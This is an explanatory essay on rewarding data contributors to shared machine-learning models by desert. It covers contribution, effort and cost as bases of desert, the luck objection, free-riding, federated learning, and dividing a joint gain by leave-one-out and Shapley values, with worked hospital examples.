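# Rewarding data contributors by desert: contribution-proportional payoffs and the free-rider problem

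## Desert, pooled data and free-riding: the basic ideas

Rewarding data contributors by desert means giving each one a return that matches what it put in. A contributor is any person or organisation that supplies data to train a shared machine-learning model. A machine-learning model is a program that gets its behaviour from examples, and it usually improves as the examples grow in number and variety. Hospitals, drug companies and farms each hold only part of the data a good model would need, so they sometimes pool their data and train one model together. Their contributions are seldom equal. One hospital may supply ten times as many scans as another, or much cleaner ones, or the only scans of a rare tumour.

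Philosophers have argued about desert since Plato, mostly with wages, prizes and punishments in mind. Computer scientists came to the subject later, while trying to get organisations to share data, and they have not always made clear which idea of fairness they meant. Carey and Wu (2025), in *Achieving Distributive Justice in Federated Learning via Uncertainty Quantification*, complain that most papers in the field choose their notion of fairness arbitrarily. So it helps to begin with the philosophers' account of what a claim of desert contains.

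### The parts of a desert claim

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert* gives the standard formula as "S deserves M in virtue of B." S is the deserver, M is some treatment or good, and B is the desert base, the fact about S that justifies giving S that treatment or good. For example, a student deserves a high grade because she wrote excellent coursework.

Carey and Wu give the example of three hospitals in one network that train a model to classify brain tumours in MR images. All three have the same funding and equipment, but hospital A chose to spend less time and money on capturing good images. The network may then want a model that works better on the data of hospitals B and C than on A's, as a reward for their efforts. B and C are the deservers, the better-performing model is what they deserve, and their care over the images is the desert base. But the worse performance on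 A's data would affect A's patients, who had no say in its imaging budget. Joel Feinberg held that a desert base must be a fact about the deserver, a condition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert* describes as perhaps the least controversial in the area. Hospital A's choice to spend less is a fact about the hospital, so it gives no reason to think that its patients deserve a worse diagnosis.

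Philosophers disagree about whether pay should be based on contribution, effort or cost borne, and they also need a rule for turning that base into an amount. Aristotle's rule was proportion, so someone twice as deserving should get twice the share. Contribution-proportional payoffs apply this rule to contribution, which requires a scale on which one contribution can be double another. Often people can only rank contributions. *What's in a Wage?* (Moriarty, 2020) makes this point about salaries, noting that it is easier to argue that one executive deserves more than a colleague than to say what either deserves in dollars.

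An entitlement has nearly the same structure as a desert claim, but its source is the rules of an existing institution or contract. Suppose that a model developer signs the same licence with two clinics, at $2 a scan. The north clinic delivers 50,000 scans, most of them similar to scans the developer already had, and collects $100,000. The south clinic delivers 1,000 scans of a rare tumour and collects $2,000, and the finished model can recognise that tumour only because of those scans. Each clinic is entitled to exactly its sum and could sue for it, but the licence terms are not enough to determine whether the south clinic deserves only a fiftieth of what the north clinic gets.

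Philosophers almost universally reject the view that people deserve whatever the rules give them, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, because some institutions are bad. The rules of slavery, for example, assigned unpaid labour to people who in no sense deserved it. When what people are entitled to differs from what they deserve, desert theorists see a reason for reform. They hold that institutions should work so that entitlements track desert, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice* explains. Similarly, a formula that pays contributors by data quality creates entitlements once the parties adopt it, but they can still ask whether the formula is a good one.

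### Looking back and looking forward

A desert payment is justified by something the recipient has done, while an incentive payment is justified by what it will bring about. According to Moriarty, if a wage is a reward, it should match the value of the work. If it is an incentive, it should be just large enough to get the worker to take the job and do it well, since anything more is waste. One payment can serve both purposes, and a deserved bonus may well make its recipient work harder next year, but the two reasons may call for different sums. Moriarty imagines two employees who do the same job equally well, one of whom loves her coworkers and would stay for less. Her wage could be lower if it were only an incentive, although her work is worth just as much.

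Translated into data, the gap can be large. Say that two laboratories each raise the value of a joint model by $100,000. One badly wants the model and would join for nothing more than a copy of it. The other has a rival offer and will stay out unless it gets $60,000 as well. Judged by contribution, they deserve equal rewards. Judged by incentives, the second should get $60,000 in cash and the first nothing. Timing separates the two reasons as well. After a contributor has handed over its data and cannot take them back, paying it will not produce those data a second time, yet the backward-looking reason to pay is as strong as before. (An incentive reason may return by another route, if future contributors are watching how the organisers treat past ones.)

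Some writers have tried to explain desert in terms of incentives. Henry Sidgwick, the nineteenth-century utilitarian, described an interpretation on which calling a reward deserved means that it is expedient to give it, so that the recipient and others will render similar services in future. Miller, in *Sidgwick and Rawls on Distributive Justice and Desert*, treats this as a substitute for desert, a "quasi-desert" that keeps some of its content. But a payment can be expedient without being deserved, or the reverse. A contributor who threatens to pull out on the last day of training may be worth buying off, though nobody would say they deserve the money. Fred Feldman and David Schmidtz have both argued that future performance can sometimes ground desert, but most desert theorists hold that it depends only on the past.

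The machine-learning literature tends to conflate the two reasons. Sim, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Collaborative Machine Learning with Incentive-Aware Model Rewards*, start from the premise that parties will share data only when they have enough incentive, and give the example of a fair reward that rises with contribution. This argument for proportional rewards depends on what motivates contributors. If they were just as willing to share for a flat fee, it would fail, but the argument from desert would not be affected.

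### Training one model on many parties' data

Collaborative learning means training a model on data from several contributors. In the simplest arrangement, everyone sends their data to a trusted central party, which trains the model and hands it out. Sim and colleagues give the example of a farmer with little land and few sensors who combines readings with other farmers to predict how weather and pests will affect the crop. But privacy or commercial secrecy often rules out sending the data anywhere.

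Federated learning is the usual answer. H. Brendan McMahan and colleagues introduced the term in 2016 for a method in which the data stay where they are and only updates to the model travel. *Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) sets out the common cycle, which goes roughly as follows:

1. A central server starts with an initial model and some settings, such as how many rounds of training to run.
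2. The server selects some of the contributors for the round and sends them the current model.
3. Each selected contributor trains that model on its own data and sends back the resulting changes.
4. The server combines the changes into a new shared model, and the cycle returns to step 2.

The best-known way to do step 4 is Federated Averaging, which weights each contributor by its number of examples. If three hospitals hold 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 images, their weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If local training moves one of the model's adjustable numbers to 0.60, 0.50 and 0.90 at the three hospitals, the server sets it to 0.36 + 0.15 + 0.09 = 0.60. Carey and Wu point out that this gives the most influence to the contributor with the largest dataset, even if its data are poor. The weights determine how much each hospital influences the model, but they are not rewards, because all three hospitals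 receive the same final model.

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz et al., 2019) distinguishes two settings. In the cross-device setting, the contributors are phones or other devices, possibly billions of them. A single training round may involve 50 to 5,000 devices, and a given device will probably take part only once. Google uses this approach for its mobile keyboard, and *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner et al., 2024) lists Apple and Meta among the other companies with systems in production. In the cross-silo setting, typically 2 to 100 organisations take part, and the server can identify each one and follow it from round to round. Rewarding by desert requires this tracking, because a scheme cannot match rewards to contributions if nobody knows who contributed what. The cross-device systems the 2019 paper describes do not use client identifiers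 at all, so rewards by desert are much easier to imagine in the cross-silo setting, for example among a dozen hospitals.

Five drug companies provide a recent cross-silo case. Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* reported in 2025 that they had teamed up to train OpenFold3, a model that predicts protein structures, on their proprietary data. Apheris, the Berlin company that runs the platform, names them as AbbVie, Johnson & Johnson, Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb and Takeda, and says that each supplied several thousand experimentally determined structures of proteins with small molecules. No company saw another's structures. On 1,056 private structures held back for testing, Apheris found that its federated model beat every model fine-tuned on one partner's data alone, which is the basic attraction of pooling. The comparison combines test structures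 from all five companies, so it doesn't show how evenly the gain was spread among them.

### What makes data good

Counting examples is a crude way to judge a contribution, because "data quality" covers several different things. Label errors are wrong answers, such as a scan that shows a tumour but is labelled "healthy". Noise is random disturbance in the examples themselves. Carey and Wu measure it through aleatoric uncertainty, the uncertainty that remains however much data of the same kind one collects. This uncertainty can come from faulty measurement, from randomness in the thing measured, or from inputs that contain too little information to determine the answer. A hospital with a cheap scanner and a hospital with unusually puzzling patients could therefore both have noisy data, though people may think they deserve quite different rewards.

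Coverage is the range of cases that a dataset includes. If certain tumour types occur only in certain regions, a hospital with flawless images from one region cannot teach a model to recognise tumours that occur only elsewhere. Relevance is how well the data suit the ways people will use the model, and contributors may disagree about it. Sim and colleagues imagine two private hospitals building a diabetes predictor together, where one cares most about accuracy for women and the other about accuracy for young patients. The hospitals may have no neutral set of test patients on which to judge what each has supplied.

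Part of what people call a dataset's quality is its novelty, which depends on what the other contributors have brought. A small dataset can be very valuable to the others if it is distinct, as Sim and colleagues note, while a large one adds little when several contributors already hold similar records. The same 5,000 scans may be very valuable to one group of hospitals and nearly worthless to another. Contributors can also alter their data before handing them over. *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* (2026) gives the examples of correcting outliers and adding shifted copies of images under the same label.

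### Why a shared model invites free-riding

Most discussions of desert concern things that run out. If three partners split $90,000, every extra dollar for one of them comes from the other two. A trained model, however, is a non-rival good, meaning that one party can use it without leaving less for others. Jones and Tonetti (2020) apply this idea to data in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*. They point out that each warehouse needs its own forklifts, but if capital were non-rival, every worker could use the economy's entire stock at once. Copying a model costs almost nothing, so three contributors to a model worth 90 on some scale of quality can each have the full 90. Sim and colleagues base their scheme on this feature because it allows the total rewards to far exceed the value of the model.

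When contributors divide money, a smaller share for one leaves more for the others. A model is non-rival, so to give one contributor less, the organisers have to deliberately make a worse copy, and that contributor's loss need not benefit anyone. It may benefit the other contributors if they are competitors, however. A drug company can run its copy of the model equally well whether or not its rivals have one, but its commercial advantage depends on whether they do. Jones and Tonetti expect firms to hoard data for this kind of reason, even where wide use would benefit society.

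If every contributor receives the same model, each bears the full burden of supplying its own data, but all share the benefit. A party can then do well by contributing little or nothing and waiting for the others. If enough parties do this, the model is poor or nobody builds it. Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya (2025), in *Incentive-Based Federated Learning*, add that hospitals with excellent data may stay away because they do not want to support partners whose data are poor or irrelevant.

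Anyone who wants to reward contributors by desert therefore has to make several choices, each of which constrains the next. The first is the desert base, which matters because a hospital with an expensive but redundant archive scores high on cost and low on contribution. If the base is contribution, the designer needs a division rule, because a joint model can't be separated into parts that each belong to one contributor. Applying the rule requires measuring how much each dataset contributed to a real model, which takes computing power and leaves room for error. The designer then has to choose whether to reward contributors with money or with a copy of the model whose quality depends on what they supplied. Finally, the designer has to consider how contributors will respond. They may collect more data or free-ride on other people's, and they may also copy or invent records to raise their scores.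 Unless they have a reason to be truthful, a scheme could follow its formula exactly and still give the largest reward to whoever padded their data best. *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* therefore studies how to design rewards that are fair and also give contributors a reason to submit their data truthfully.

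## What earns the reward: contribution, effort or cost

Aristotle thought virtue the best basis for distributing economic goods, but most modern desert theorists follow John Locke, who argued that people deserve the products of their own labour. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on distributive justice, their proposals fall broadly into three groups, which reward people for the value of what they contribute, the effort they put in, or the costs they incur. In many jobs, people who work harder also tend to produce more and give up more, but in a data pool the most valuable contribution can take little effort and cost little. A hospital may export ten years of excellent scans in an afternoon, at almost no cost, and improve the model more than another hospital that spent months preparing its records.

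### Three candidates

The political theorist David Miller, a leading defender of rewarding contribution, holds that people who voluntarily use their abilities to benefit others should expect rewards in proportion to the value of what they contribute. Miller's *In Defence of Desert* describes two people who try equally hard to rescue a cat from a tree. One is agile and succeeds, and the other is clumsy and fails. Miller's colleague G. A. Cohen insisted that the owner should thank them equally, but Miller thought the agile one deserved more. Miller also makes the practical argument that institutions trying to reward desert usually look at what people achieved, because intentions are hard to observe.

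A data pool could measure a hospital's contribution by how much its data improve the model, for example by how many more test patients the model diagnoses correctly. According to Brouwer and Mulligan's *Why not be a desertist?* (2018), Miller measures contribution by adding up the most that consumers would pay for it, while Mulligan measures it by the additional output. Counting correct diagnoses resembles Mulligan's measure. Miller's would also depend on how much those diagnoses are worth to people, so catching ten more deadly tumours could count for more than catching a hundred more hairline fractures.

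Henry Sidgwick saw a problem with measuring contribution by market value. The price of a service falls when more people offer it, yet it seems odd that someone should deserve less merely because others offer the same service. The same problem arises when a hospital's scans lose value because another hospital adds nearly identical ones to the pool. A defender of rewarding contribution can reply that desert depends on usefulness to others, and that redundant scans are less useful.

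Wojciech Sadurski and A. J. M. Milne prefer effort as the basis of desert. *Autonomy and Desert* quotes Sadurski as holding that judgments of desert are always about people we hold responsible for their actions. People seem to have more control over how hard they try than over how well they succeed, and the clumsy rescuer did as much as anyone could ask. A pool could record effort as hours of careful labelling, perhaps with two radiologists tracing each tumour separately and a third settling their disagreements. But a hospital could easily run up hours, for example by spending 500 of them tracing by hand what software would trace equally well in a minute. Miller argues that effort counts towards desert only when it is intelligently directed and likely to produce something valuable, so desert based on effort depends partly on expected contribution.

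James Dick and Julian Lamont hold that pay should compensate people for what they give up to do their work. On this view, a dangerous job should pay more than a safe one of equal value, because the worker gives up more. Brouwer and Mulligan show the appeal of this idea with the case of Tracy, who is injured saving her neighbour Shirley from a burning house and needs expensive treatment. Brouwer and Mulligan argue that justice requires society to compensate her. But they reject the view that what a rescuer loses determines what she deserves. In a second case, a woman rushes out of her own mansion to save a child, and the mansion burns down. They think she deserves thanks, admiration and some compensation, but probably not the millions it would take to replace the mansion.

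A pool could add up costs from invoices and timesheets, and put a price on risk. If a hospital has a 1% chance of paying $2 million in damages for leaked patient records, its expected cost is $20,000. But much of the harm would fall on the patients, and a hospital has no claim to compensation for a risk that other people bear.

### Three hospitals, ranked three ways

Suppose three hospitals train a tumour model together and have $100,000 of licence income to share. City Hospital has wealthy donors and the best scanners, and its staff label the images quickly. Valley Hospital has old scanners, but its radiologists label with great care. They earn $10 an hour, so 600 hours of their work costs $6,000. Island Hospital serves a population so small that neighbours could recognise a patient from an age and a diagnosis. It must pay for lawyers and for extra work to disguise the records, and it still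 bears the $20,000 risk of a leak.

The table shows how the money would be split in proportion to each base. For simplicity, the improvements in accuracy in this example can be added together, though real ones seldom can.

| Hospital | By contribution (gain in accuracy) | By effort (hours of labelling) | By cost (money and risk) |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 6 points: $60,000 | 150 hours: $15,000 | $24,000: $30,000 |
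| Valley | 3 points: $30,000 | 600 hours: $60,000 | $8,000: $10,000 |
| Island | 1 point: $10,000 | 250 hours: $25,000 | $48,000: $60,000 |

City earns four times as much if the pool pays by contribution as it does if the pool pays by effort. Island would lose $38,000 if the pool paid by contribution, not counting the model's value to it. That would give Island a good reason to stay out, even though it might deserve only $10,000.

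Unlike contribution and effort, cost determines how much each hospital is owed. Paying back everyone's costs would take $80,000, and a principle of compensation gives no reason to favor one hospital over another when dividing the remaining $20,000. The cost column still divides that remainder in proportion to cost, which leaves Island with $12,000 more than it lost.

The hospitals could also mix the bases. John Stuart Mill thought that only social utility, not justice alone, could settle the choice between effort and contribution. Miller replies that we can reward each separately, as a school does when it gives one prize for the best results and another for trying hardest, or combine them with weights. If contribution and effort each count for half, City gets $37,500, Valley $45,000 and Island $17,500. City overtakes Valley only when contribution counts for more than 60%. Rawls and Sidgwick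 considered any such weighting arbitrary. Miller answers that neither explains why people could not make consistent judgments about the weights. That is a fair reply, but consistency would not be enough here. If one panel consistently gave contribution a weight of 55% and another 65%, they would disagree about which hospital deserves the most.

### The luck objection

A donor gave City its scanners, so City did not earn them. Hospitals do not choose which diseases are common nearby, but this also affects what their data are worth.

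John Rawls made the best-known argument of this kind in *A Theory of Justice*. He begins with the claim, which Miller quotes, that "no one deserves his place in the distribution of native endowments", and adds that no one deserves their starting place in society either. He then says the same of effort, because the character that enables people to work at developing their abilities depends largely on fortunate family and social circumstances. He concludes that the more advantaged cannot claim to deserve a scheme that lets them gain without contributing to the welfare of others. This argument threatens Valley's claim as well as City's, since Valley's radiologists may be careful because they happened to train under a careful teacher.

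Miller finds a hidden premise in this argument, that to deserve something on the basis of X, a person must also deserve X and everything that went into it. Alan Zaitchik showed that this premise leads to an endless regress, because if I must deserve whatever makes me deserving, I must also deserve whatever made me deserve that. Nobody could then deserve anything, including an apology or a punishment. George Sher added that nobody has done anything to deserve being born or having air to breathe, so undeserved preconditions can't be enough to cancel desert. A more modest premise would discount only the advantages that some people have and others lack. Sher argued against applying this premise to effort, because people who make different amounts of effort may still have had the same capacity for it.

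According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Zaitchik and Sher clearly refuted the strong form of Rawls's argument, but luck remains a problem for desert, especially when desert is based on productivity. Most people accept that a hospital can deserve credit for using good scanners well without first deserving the scanners. It is harder to accept that City deserves twice Valley's payment when the donor's gift explains the whole difference.

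Miller would base the reward only on performance. In his example, Usain Bolt deserved a gold medal for running 100 metres in 9.69 seconds, regardless of how much he owed to his genes and how much to training. The example is persuasive partly because a sprint is meant to find the fastest runner. The hospitals were trying to build a good model, so it is less obvious that they should treat their pool as a contest. Miller also concedes that desert does not settle how large rewards should be.

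Miller's view does exclude some luck, because a deserving person must have intended the outcome and brought it about through her own powers, not in some freakish way. *Autonomy and Desert* quotes his example of someone who catches a wanted man because the floor collapses and drops them on top of him. That person may be entitled to the reward but does not deserve it. Suppose a hospital digitised its archive for billing and later joined the pool. It meant to supply useful data but did not know that the archive contained 40 cases of a tumour the model could not yet recognise. The hospital plausibly deserves payment for an ordinary archive. Miller's condition does not settle whether it also deserves the extra value of those 40 cases, because it leaves open how specific the intention must be.

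### Rewarding contributions that came by luck

Brouwer and Mulligan argue that people deserve rewards for their contributions even when those contributions come from brute luck, meaning luck they did not choose or could not control. They reject luck egalitarianism, the view that inequalities are acceptable when they result from people's choices and unjust when they result from unchosen circumstances. Bill Gates did not choose his intelligence or his wealthy parents, so a luck egalitarian would redistribute what he gained from them. Brouwer and Mulligan object that Gates made a real contribution to society and still deserves something for it.

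They separate several kinds of luck that a theory of desert might want to discount:

- Performance luck consists of unforeseeable events that affect how well someone does, such as the sudden death of a major competitor. For a hospital, it might be a rival leaving the pool, which makes its own scans much scarcer.
- Social luck includes having rich parents, or for a hospital, rich donors.
- Natural luck includes inborn intelligence. The nearest equivalent for a hospital is probably the pattern of disease in its region.

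The "conventional view" corrects only for performance luck, so City would keep its full reward. Stricter versions also correct for social luck and some natural luck, so City would keep less, though still more than under luck egalitarianism.

Their other example compares two stay-at-home parents, Ann, who chose to have a child, and Nancy, who became pregnant because contraception failed. Brouwer and Mulligan think both deserve an income for raising the next generation, and that it would be strange to pay only one of them. I doubt this helps City much, because Ann and Nancy do the same work and luck affects only how they came to do it. The matching case would be two hospitals that label equally well, one that volunteered and one that a regulator made take part. But with City and Valley, luck makes one hospital's work produce more than the other's. The Gates case is closer, but Brouwer and Mulligan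 add that society has separate reasons to encourage people like Gates, so some readers may approve of his reward for those reasons rather than because he deserves it.

### Does desert require responsibility?

According to the responsibility principle, people can deserve something on a certain basis only if they are responsible for having that basis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desert cites Rawls, James Rachels and Sadurski for versions of it. The principle explains why an innocent man does not deserve punishment even if punishing him would deter crime. He is not responsible for his punishment being useful.

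In Fred Feldman's counterexample, customers at a restaurant fall ill because the kitchen served spoiled food. They deserve compensation because the restaurant harmed them, even though they are not responsible for the harm. Similarly, a woman may deserve an apology for an insult she did nothing to invite, and a sick child deserves his parents' care and sympathy.

These three cases show that the principle is false as a claim about all desert. But none of them involves a reward, so they don't refute John Kleinig's narrower claim, quoted in *Autonomy and Desert*, that rewards and punishments presuppose responsibility. His claim suggests that a pool should treat compensation and reward differently. Island could deserve compensation for the cost of protecting its patients' privacy, even though it did not choose to serve a small island. To deserve a bonus for improving the model, it would have to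 be responsible for the improvement in some way.

### Scanlon's objection

T. M. Scanlon doubts that any of these bases can justify unequal economic rewards. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he considers moral merit, productive effort, socially valuable contribution and special talent, and argues that each either is not a desert base or cannot explain why some people should receive more from their country than others. He accepts that people can have a claim to different amounts under the rules of a just institution, but holds that something other than desert has to justify those rules.

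Scanlon's view would imply that City should get its $60,000 if the hospitals' contract pays by contribution and is fair. If Valley asks why the contract should pay by contribution, "because City contributed more" only repeats the rule. A better answer might be that the rule attracts good data and so helps patients everywhere, but that justifies the rule by incentives rather than desert.

The encyclopedia suggests that a desertist could reply that citizens deserve to live under such a system, because they need it to flourish and cannot set it up alone. Desert would then justify the institution as well as the payments within it. I'm not sure this answers Scanlon. Everyone needs a working economic system about equally, so that need does not explain why the system should pay some people more than others. A defender of contribution would do better to deny that the rule needs further justification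 and say that greater contributions simply deserve greater rewards, as better essays deserve better grades. Scanlon would not accept this, and the disagreement seems to be about whether money is enough like a grade for the comparison to hold.

One can reject economic desert without rejecting desert altogether. *Distributive Justice and Economic Desert* argues that desert is central to how we treat one another as responsible agents, but that economic desert is not crucial to that practice. On this view, the hospitals could still owe Valley's radiologists gratitude and praise for their care, whatever the contract paid.

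### Data gathered passively or without consent

The hospitals chose to join the pool, but their patients mostly went in for a scan because they were ill. People whose forum posts end up in a chatbot's training data are even further from having chosen to contribute, since nobody asked them and they may never find out. Whether such people can deserve payment depends heavily on whether desert is based on contribution, effort or cost.

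Data contributors have a stronger claim to a reward because their data improved the model, but Miller's condition also requires that they intended the outcome. Someone who explains online how to fix a boiler intends to help strangers, and the chatbot's users benefit much as the original readers did. A patient having a scan, or a phone owner whose location an app records, has no comparable intention. Brian Barry held that we can speak of rewards only where there is voluntary effort at some point, which would include the writer and probably exclude the phone owner. Even the writer's share would be tiny. If a company set aside $1 billion for 10 billion equally useful posts, each post would earn ten cents.

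Effort gives writers a much larger claim, because a post takes just as long to write whether or not it improves a model. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (2025) estimates that AI systems rely on billions of dollars' worth of unpaid labour. It concludes that paying for this labour, even at low rates, would make training at current scales unaffordable for all but the richest organisations. The writers may still deserve the money even if most organisations can't afford to pay it. A stronger objection to paying them is that they wrote for other purposes, and many have already got what they wanted, such as a salary or a grateful reader.

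Copyright scholars have long had a version of this argument. The labour-desert theory of copyright, which draws on Locke, holds that creators have a right to the fruits of their labour. But in *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991), the US Supreme Court ruled that copyright requires creativity, not just effort. *The algorithmic muse and the public domain* (2025) asks whose labour an AI-generated image contains: the user's, the engineers' or that of the many people who made the training data. It argues that writing a prompt should not earn a user ownership of the whole image, since the right would far exceed the labour. By the same reasoning, an artist who made one of a billion training images has a claim to something, but not to the model's whole output.

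Cost looks like a more promising basis for paying people who never consented, since they may lose privacy, or lose work to a model that imitates them. But the cost principle of Dick and Lamont covers only costs that people incur in their work, and a patient whose records leak was not working. Feldman's restaurant customers are a closer match, because they deserve compensation for harm that someone did to them, and the amount depends on the harm. If a company trains on two stolen diaries and only one improves the model, both diarists have the same complaint, but payment by contribution would compensate only one of them.

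Goetze (2024), in *AI Art is Theft*, similarly concludes that image generators involve an unethical kind of labour theft. If so, a good royalty formula would not be enough to right the wrong, just as a thief cannot settle matters by paying a fair price afterwards. *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (2025) likewise holds that for personal projects, compensation may not be enough without informed consent. It also reports that some creative workers do not want credit for training a model because they worry about how its output might affect their reputations.

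Theories of desert disagree about whether someone who contributes by doing wrong deserves a reward. Suppose City added its patients' scans to the pool without permission, and they improved the model by six points. Brouwer and Mulligan accept that contribution theories like theirs could require rewarding even vicious people. Knight, in *Responsibility, Desert, and Justice*, argues that desert is always a moral notion. A concentration camp guard can be responsible in one sense by staying at his post, but that does not make him deserving. On Knight's view, if taking the scans was wrong, City deserves no reward for them, however useful they were. A contribution theorist could instead say that City deserves both its $60,000 and a penalty. Under either answer, the patients get nothing. Intermediaries often keep the money even when nobody has broken a rule. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025)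 found that only 7 of 24 major data deals compensated the people who originally created the data.

Some philosophers have looked for a claim that does not depend on individual desert. *Collective ownership of AI* (Furendal, 2024) discusses the argument that training AI systems encloses data, much as landowners once fenced off common land, and that this is a reason to own the technology collectively. If the argument works, nobody has to prove how much their posts improved a model or how long those posts took to write. But it also gives someone who wrote a thousand careful answers no larger a claim than someone who never posted.

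## Dividing a joint result among contributors

City, Valley and Island could split their income by contribution because their gains in accuracy added up. But when real datasets overlap, the joint model improves by less than the sum of the separate gains. Some datasets are also useful only in combination with others. A pool that pays by contribution therefore needs a rule for dividing the joint gain among its members.

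### A value for every coalition

Methods for dividing a joint result usually start with a value function, v, which assigns a number to every coalition (any subset of the contributors). The number represents the quality of the model that the coalition could train on its pooled data. An empty coalition has a value of zero. Chen (2020), in *Fair Multi-party Machine Learning*, points out that the number could be a model's score on test data or a statistical measure, and that different choices lead to different outcomes. Sim and colleagues use information gain, the amount by which the data reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

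They give an example with two contributors, which could be two hospitals:

- v(1) = 7, the value of the model hospital 1 could train alone
- v(2) = 5, the value of the model hospital 2 could train alone
- v(1,2) = 8, the value of the model they could train together

The joint model is worth 8, not 7 + 5 = 12, because the two datasets overlap. A hospital's marginal contribution, the rise in v when it joins, therefore depends on whether the other has already joined. Hospital 1 adds 7 if it joins first and 3 if it joins second. Hospital 2 adds 5 if it joins first and 1 if it joins second.

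We can also group the 8 points in the example by which hospital could have supplied them. Only hospital 1 could have supplied 3 of them, and only hospital 2 could have supplied 1. Either hospital could have supplied the other 4, and the rules for dividing the 8 points differ mainly in how they treat these 4.

The points measure model quality. To convert them into money, suppose a company pays the hospitals $80,000 to use the joint model. Each point of credit is then worth $10,000.

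### Paying for stand-alone value or for the loss from leaving

The simplest rule divides the 8 points in proportion to what each dataset is worth alone. Hospital 1 gets 8 × 7/12, or 4.67, and hospital 2 gets 8 × 5/12, or 3.33. This is easy to calculate, but the ratio between the two shares would be the same whether hospital 2's data repeated hospital 1's or covered different patients. The rule also cannot be applied when both datasets are worth nothing alone, which may happen if one hospital has the scans and the other has the matching diagnoses.

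Leave-one-out pays each contributor the value that would be lost if it left. Without hospital 1 the value would fall from 8 to 5, so hospital 1 gets 3. Without hospital 2 it would fall from 8 to 7, so hospital 2 gets 1. These payments total 4. The other 4 points are the overlap, which the pool would keep if either hospital left, so neither is paid for them. If the hospitals had identical datasets, leave-one-out would pay both of them nothing, even though the model could not exist without data from at least one of them. *Local Shapley* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) similarly notes that leave-one-out methods cannot capture interactions among data points.

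When datasets complement each other, leave-one-out payments add up to more than the joint result is worth. Suppose one hospital's scans and another's diagnoses are worthless apart and worth 8 points together. Removing either hospital's data would reduce the value from 8 to 0, so each hospital is owed 8 points, for a total of 16.

Both errors arise because leave-one-out gives every contributor the credit it would get for joining last, although only one of them can be last. If contributors join one at a time and each gets credit for what it adds, the credits always add up to the total value. In the 7, 5, 8 example, they are 7 + 1 in one order and 5 + 3 in the other. Leave-one-out payments fall short of the total when data overlap, because each contributor adds least when it joins last, and exceed the total when data are complementary, because each then adds most.

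If the datasets are independent of one another once the parameters are known, as Sim and colleagues assume, information gain follows the overlapping pattern. It is then submodular, meaning that a contributor never adds more to a larger coalition than to a smaller one inside it. Leave-one-out rewards can therefore total less than the pool's information gain, but never more.

With three or more contributors, the two effects can cancel out. De Clippel and Rozen (2020), in *Fairness through the Lens of Cooperative Game Theory*, describe three musicians who cannot perform alone. Musicians 1 and 2 can earn $800 as a duo, 1 and 3 can earn $600, and 2 and 3 can earn $400. The trio earns $900. Under leave-one-out, they receive $500, $300 and $100 respectively, which happen to add up to exactly $900.

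But it would pay musicians 1 and 2 no more if they could earn $850 as a duo instead of $800, because each musician's payment depends only on what the trio earns and what the other two earn as a duo. Payments based on stand-alone value would not change either. Sim and colleagues reject both rules because they think a contributor who becomes more valuable to some coalition should get more, all else equal.

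### Wages and the adding-up problem

Economists had already faced the same problem with wages. In *The Distribution of Wealth* (1899), the American economist John Bates Clark argued that under free competition a worker's wage equals the marginal product of labour, the extra output from one more worker. Clark concluded that competition gives workers and the owners of capital as much wealth as each creates. If that were true, market wages would satisfy a principle of desert based on contribution.

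Clark's theory needs the payments to add up to the whole output. A theorem of the eighteenth-century mathematician Leonhard Euler shows that they do if production has constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling every input doubles the output. For a factory with L workers and K machines, the theorem says:

output = L × (marginal product of a worker) + K × (marginal product of a machine)

Suppose a factory's hourly output is the square root of L × K, where L is the number of workers and K is the number of machines. With 100 workers and 400 machines, it makes 200 units an hour. One more worker would add about 1 unit, and one more machine about 0.25. Paying for every worker and machine at those rates takes 100 × 1 + 400 × 0.25 = 200 units, which is the entire output.

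Data pools usually fail to meet this condition, because doubling the data rarely doubles the quality of a model. If quality equals the square root of the number of records, 10,000 records produce a model worth 100 points, and the last record adds about 0.005 points. Paying contributors that amount for every record would distribute only 50 points, half of the total.

The theorem also concerns very small changes, and a hospital that withdraws its whole archive makes a large one. In the factory, output would fall by 200 if either all the workers left or all the machines disappeared. Measured this way, workers and machines together seem to have contributed 400 units to an output of 200.

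### The Shapley value

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed averaging each contributor's marginal contribution over every order in which the contributors could join. Hospital 1 adds 7 points if it joins first and 3 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is 5. Hospital 2 adds 5 if it joins first and 1 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is 3. The additions total 8 in each order, so the averages also total 8. Each hospital gets credit for the points that only it could supply plus half of the 4 points that either could supply. Hospital 1 therefore gets $50,000 of the company's $80,000, and hospital 2 gets $30,000.

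For n contributors, the share of contributor i is:

φ(i) = sum over all coalitions S without i of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The first bracket is the fraction of all possible orders in which exactly the members of the coalition S come before i, where |S| is the number of members and n! means n × (n − 1) × … × 1. The second is what i adds to S. The three musicians can join in six orders. Musician 1 comes first in two of them and adds nothing, comes second after musician 2 in one and adds $800, comes second after musician 3 in one and adds $600, and comes last in two and adds $500 each time. The total is $2,400 over six orders, an average of $400. The same calculation gives musician 2 $300 and musician 3 $200.

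A full calculation needs v for every coalition, and 20 hospitals can form more than a million coalitions, so the result has to be estimated for larger pools.

Sim and colleagues calculated Shapley values for three parties with 250 artificial data points each. Party 1's points covered the whole range of one input, while party 2's covered only the lower half and party 3's only the upper half. Their Shapley values were 34.57, 29.24 and 30.78, respectively. Parties 2 and 3 came fairly close to party 1 because each had data from the half of the range that the other lacked.

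### Does desert support the axioms?

Shapley proved that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies the axioms of efficiency, symmetry, null player and additivity. A designer who accepts all four has to accept it, so anyone who defends the Shapley value as a measure of desert should be able to defend each axiom.

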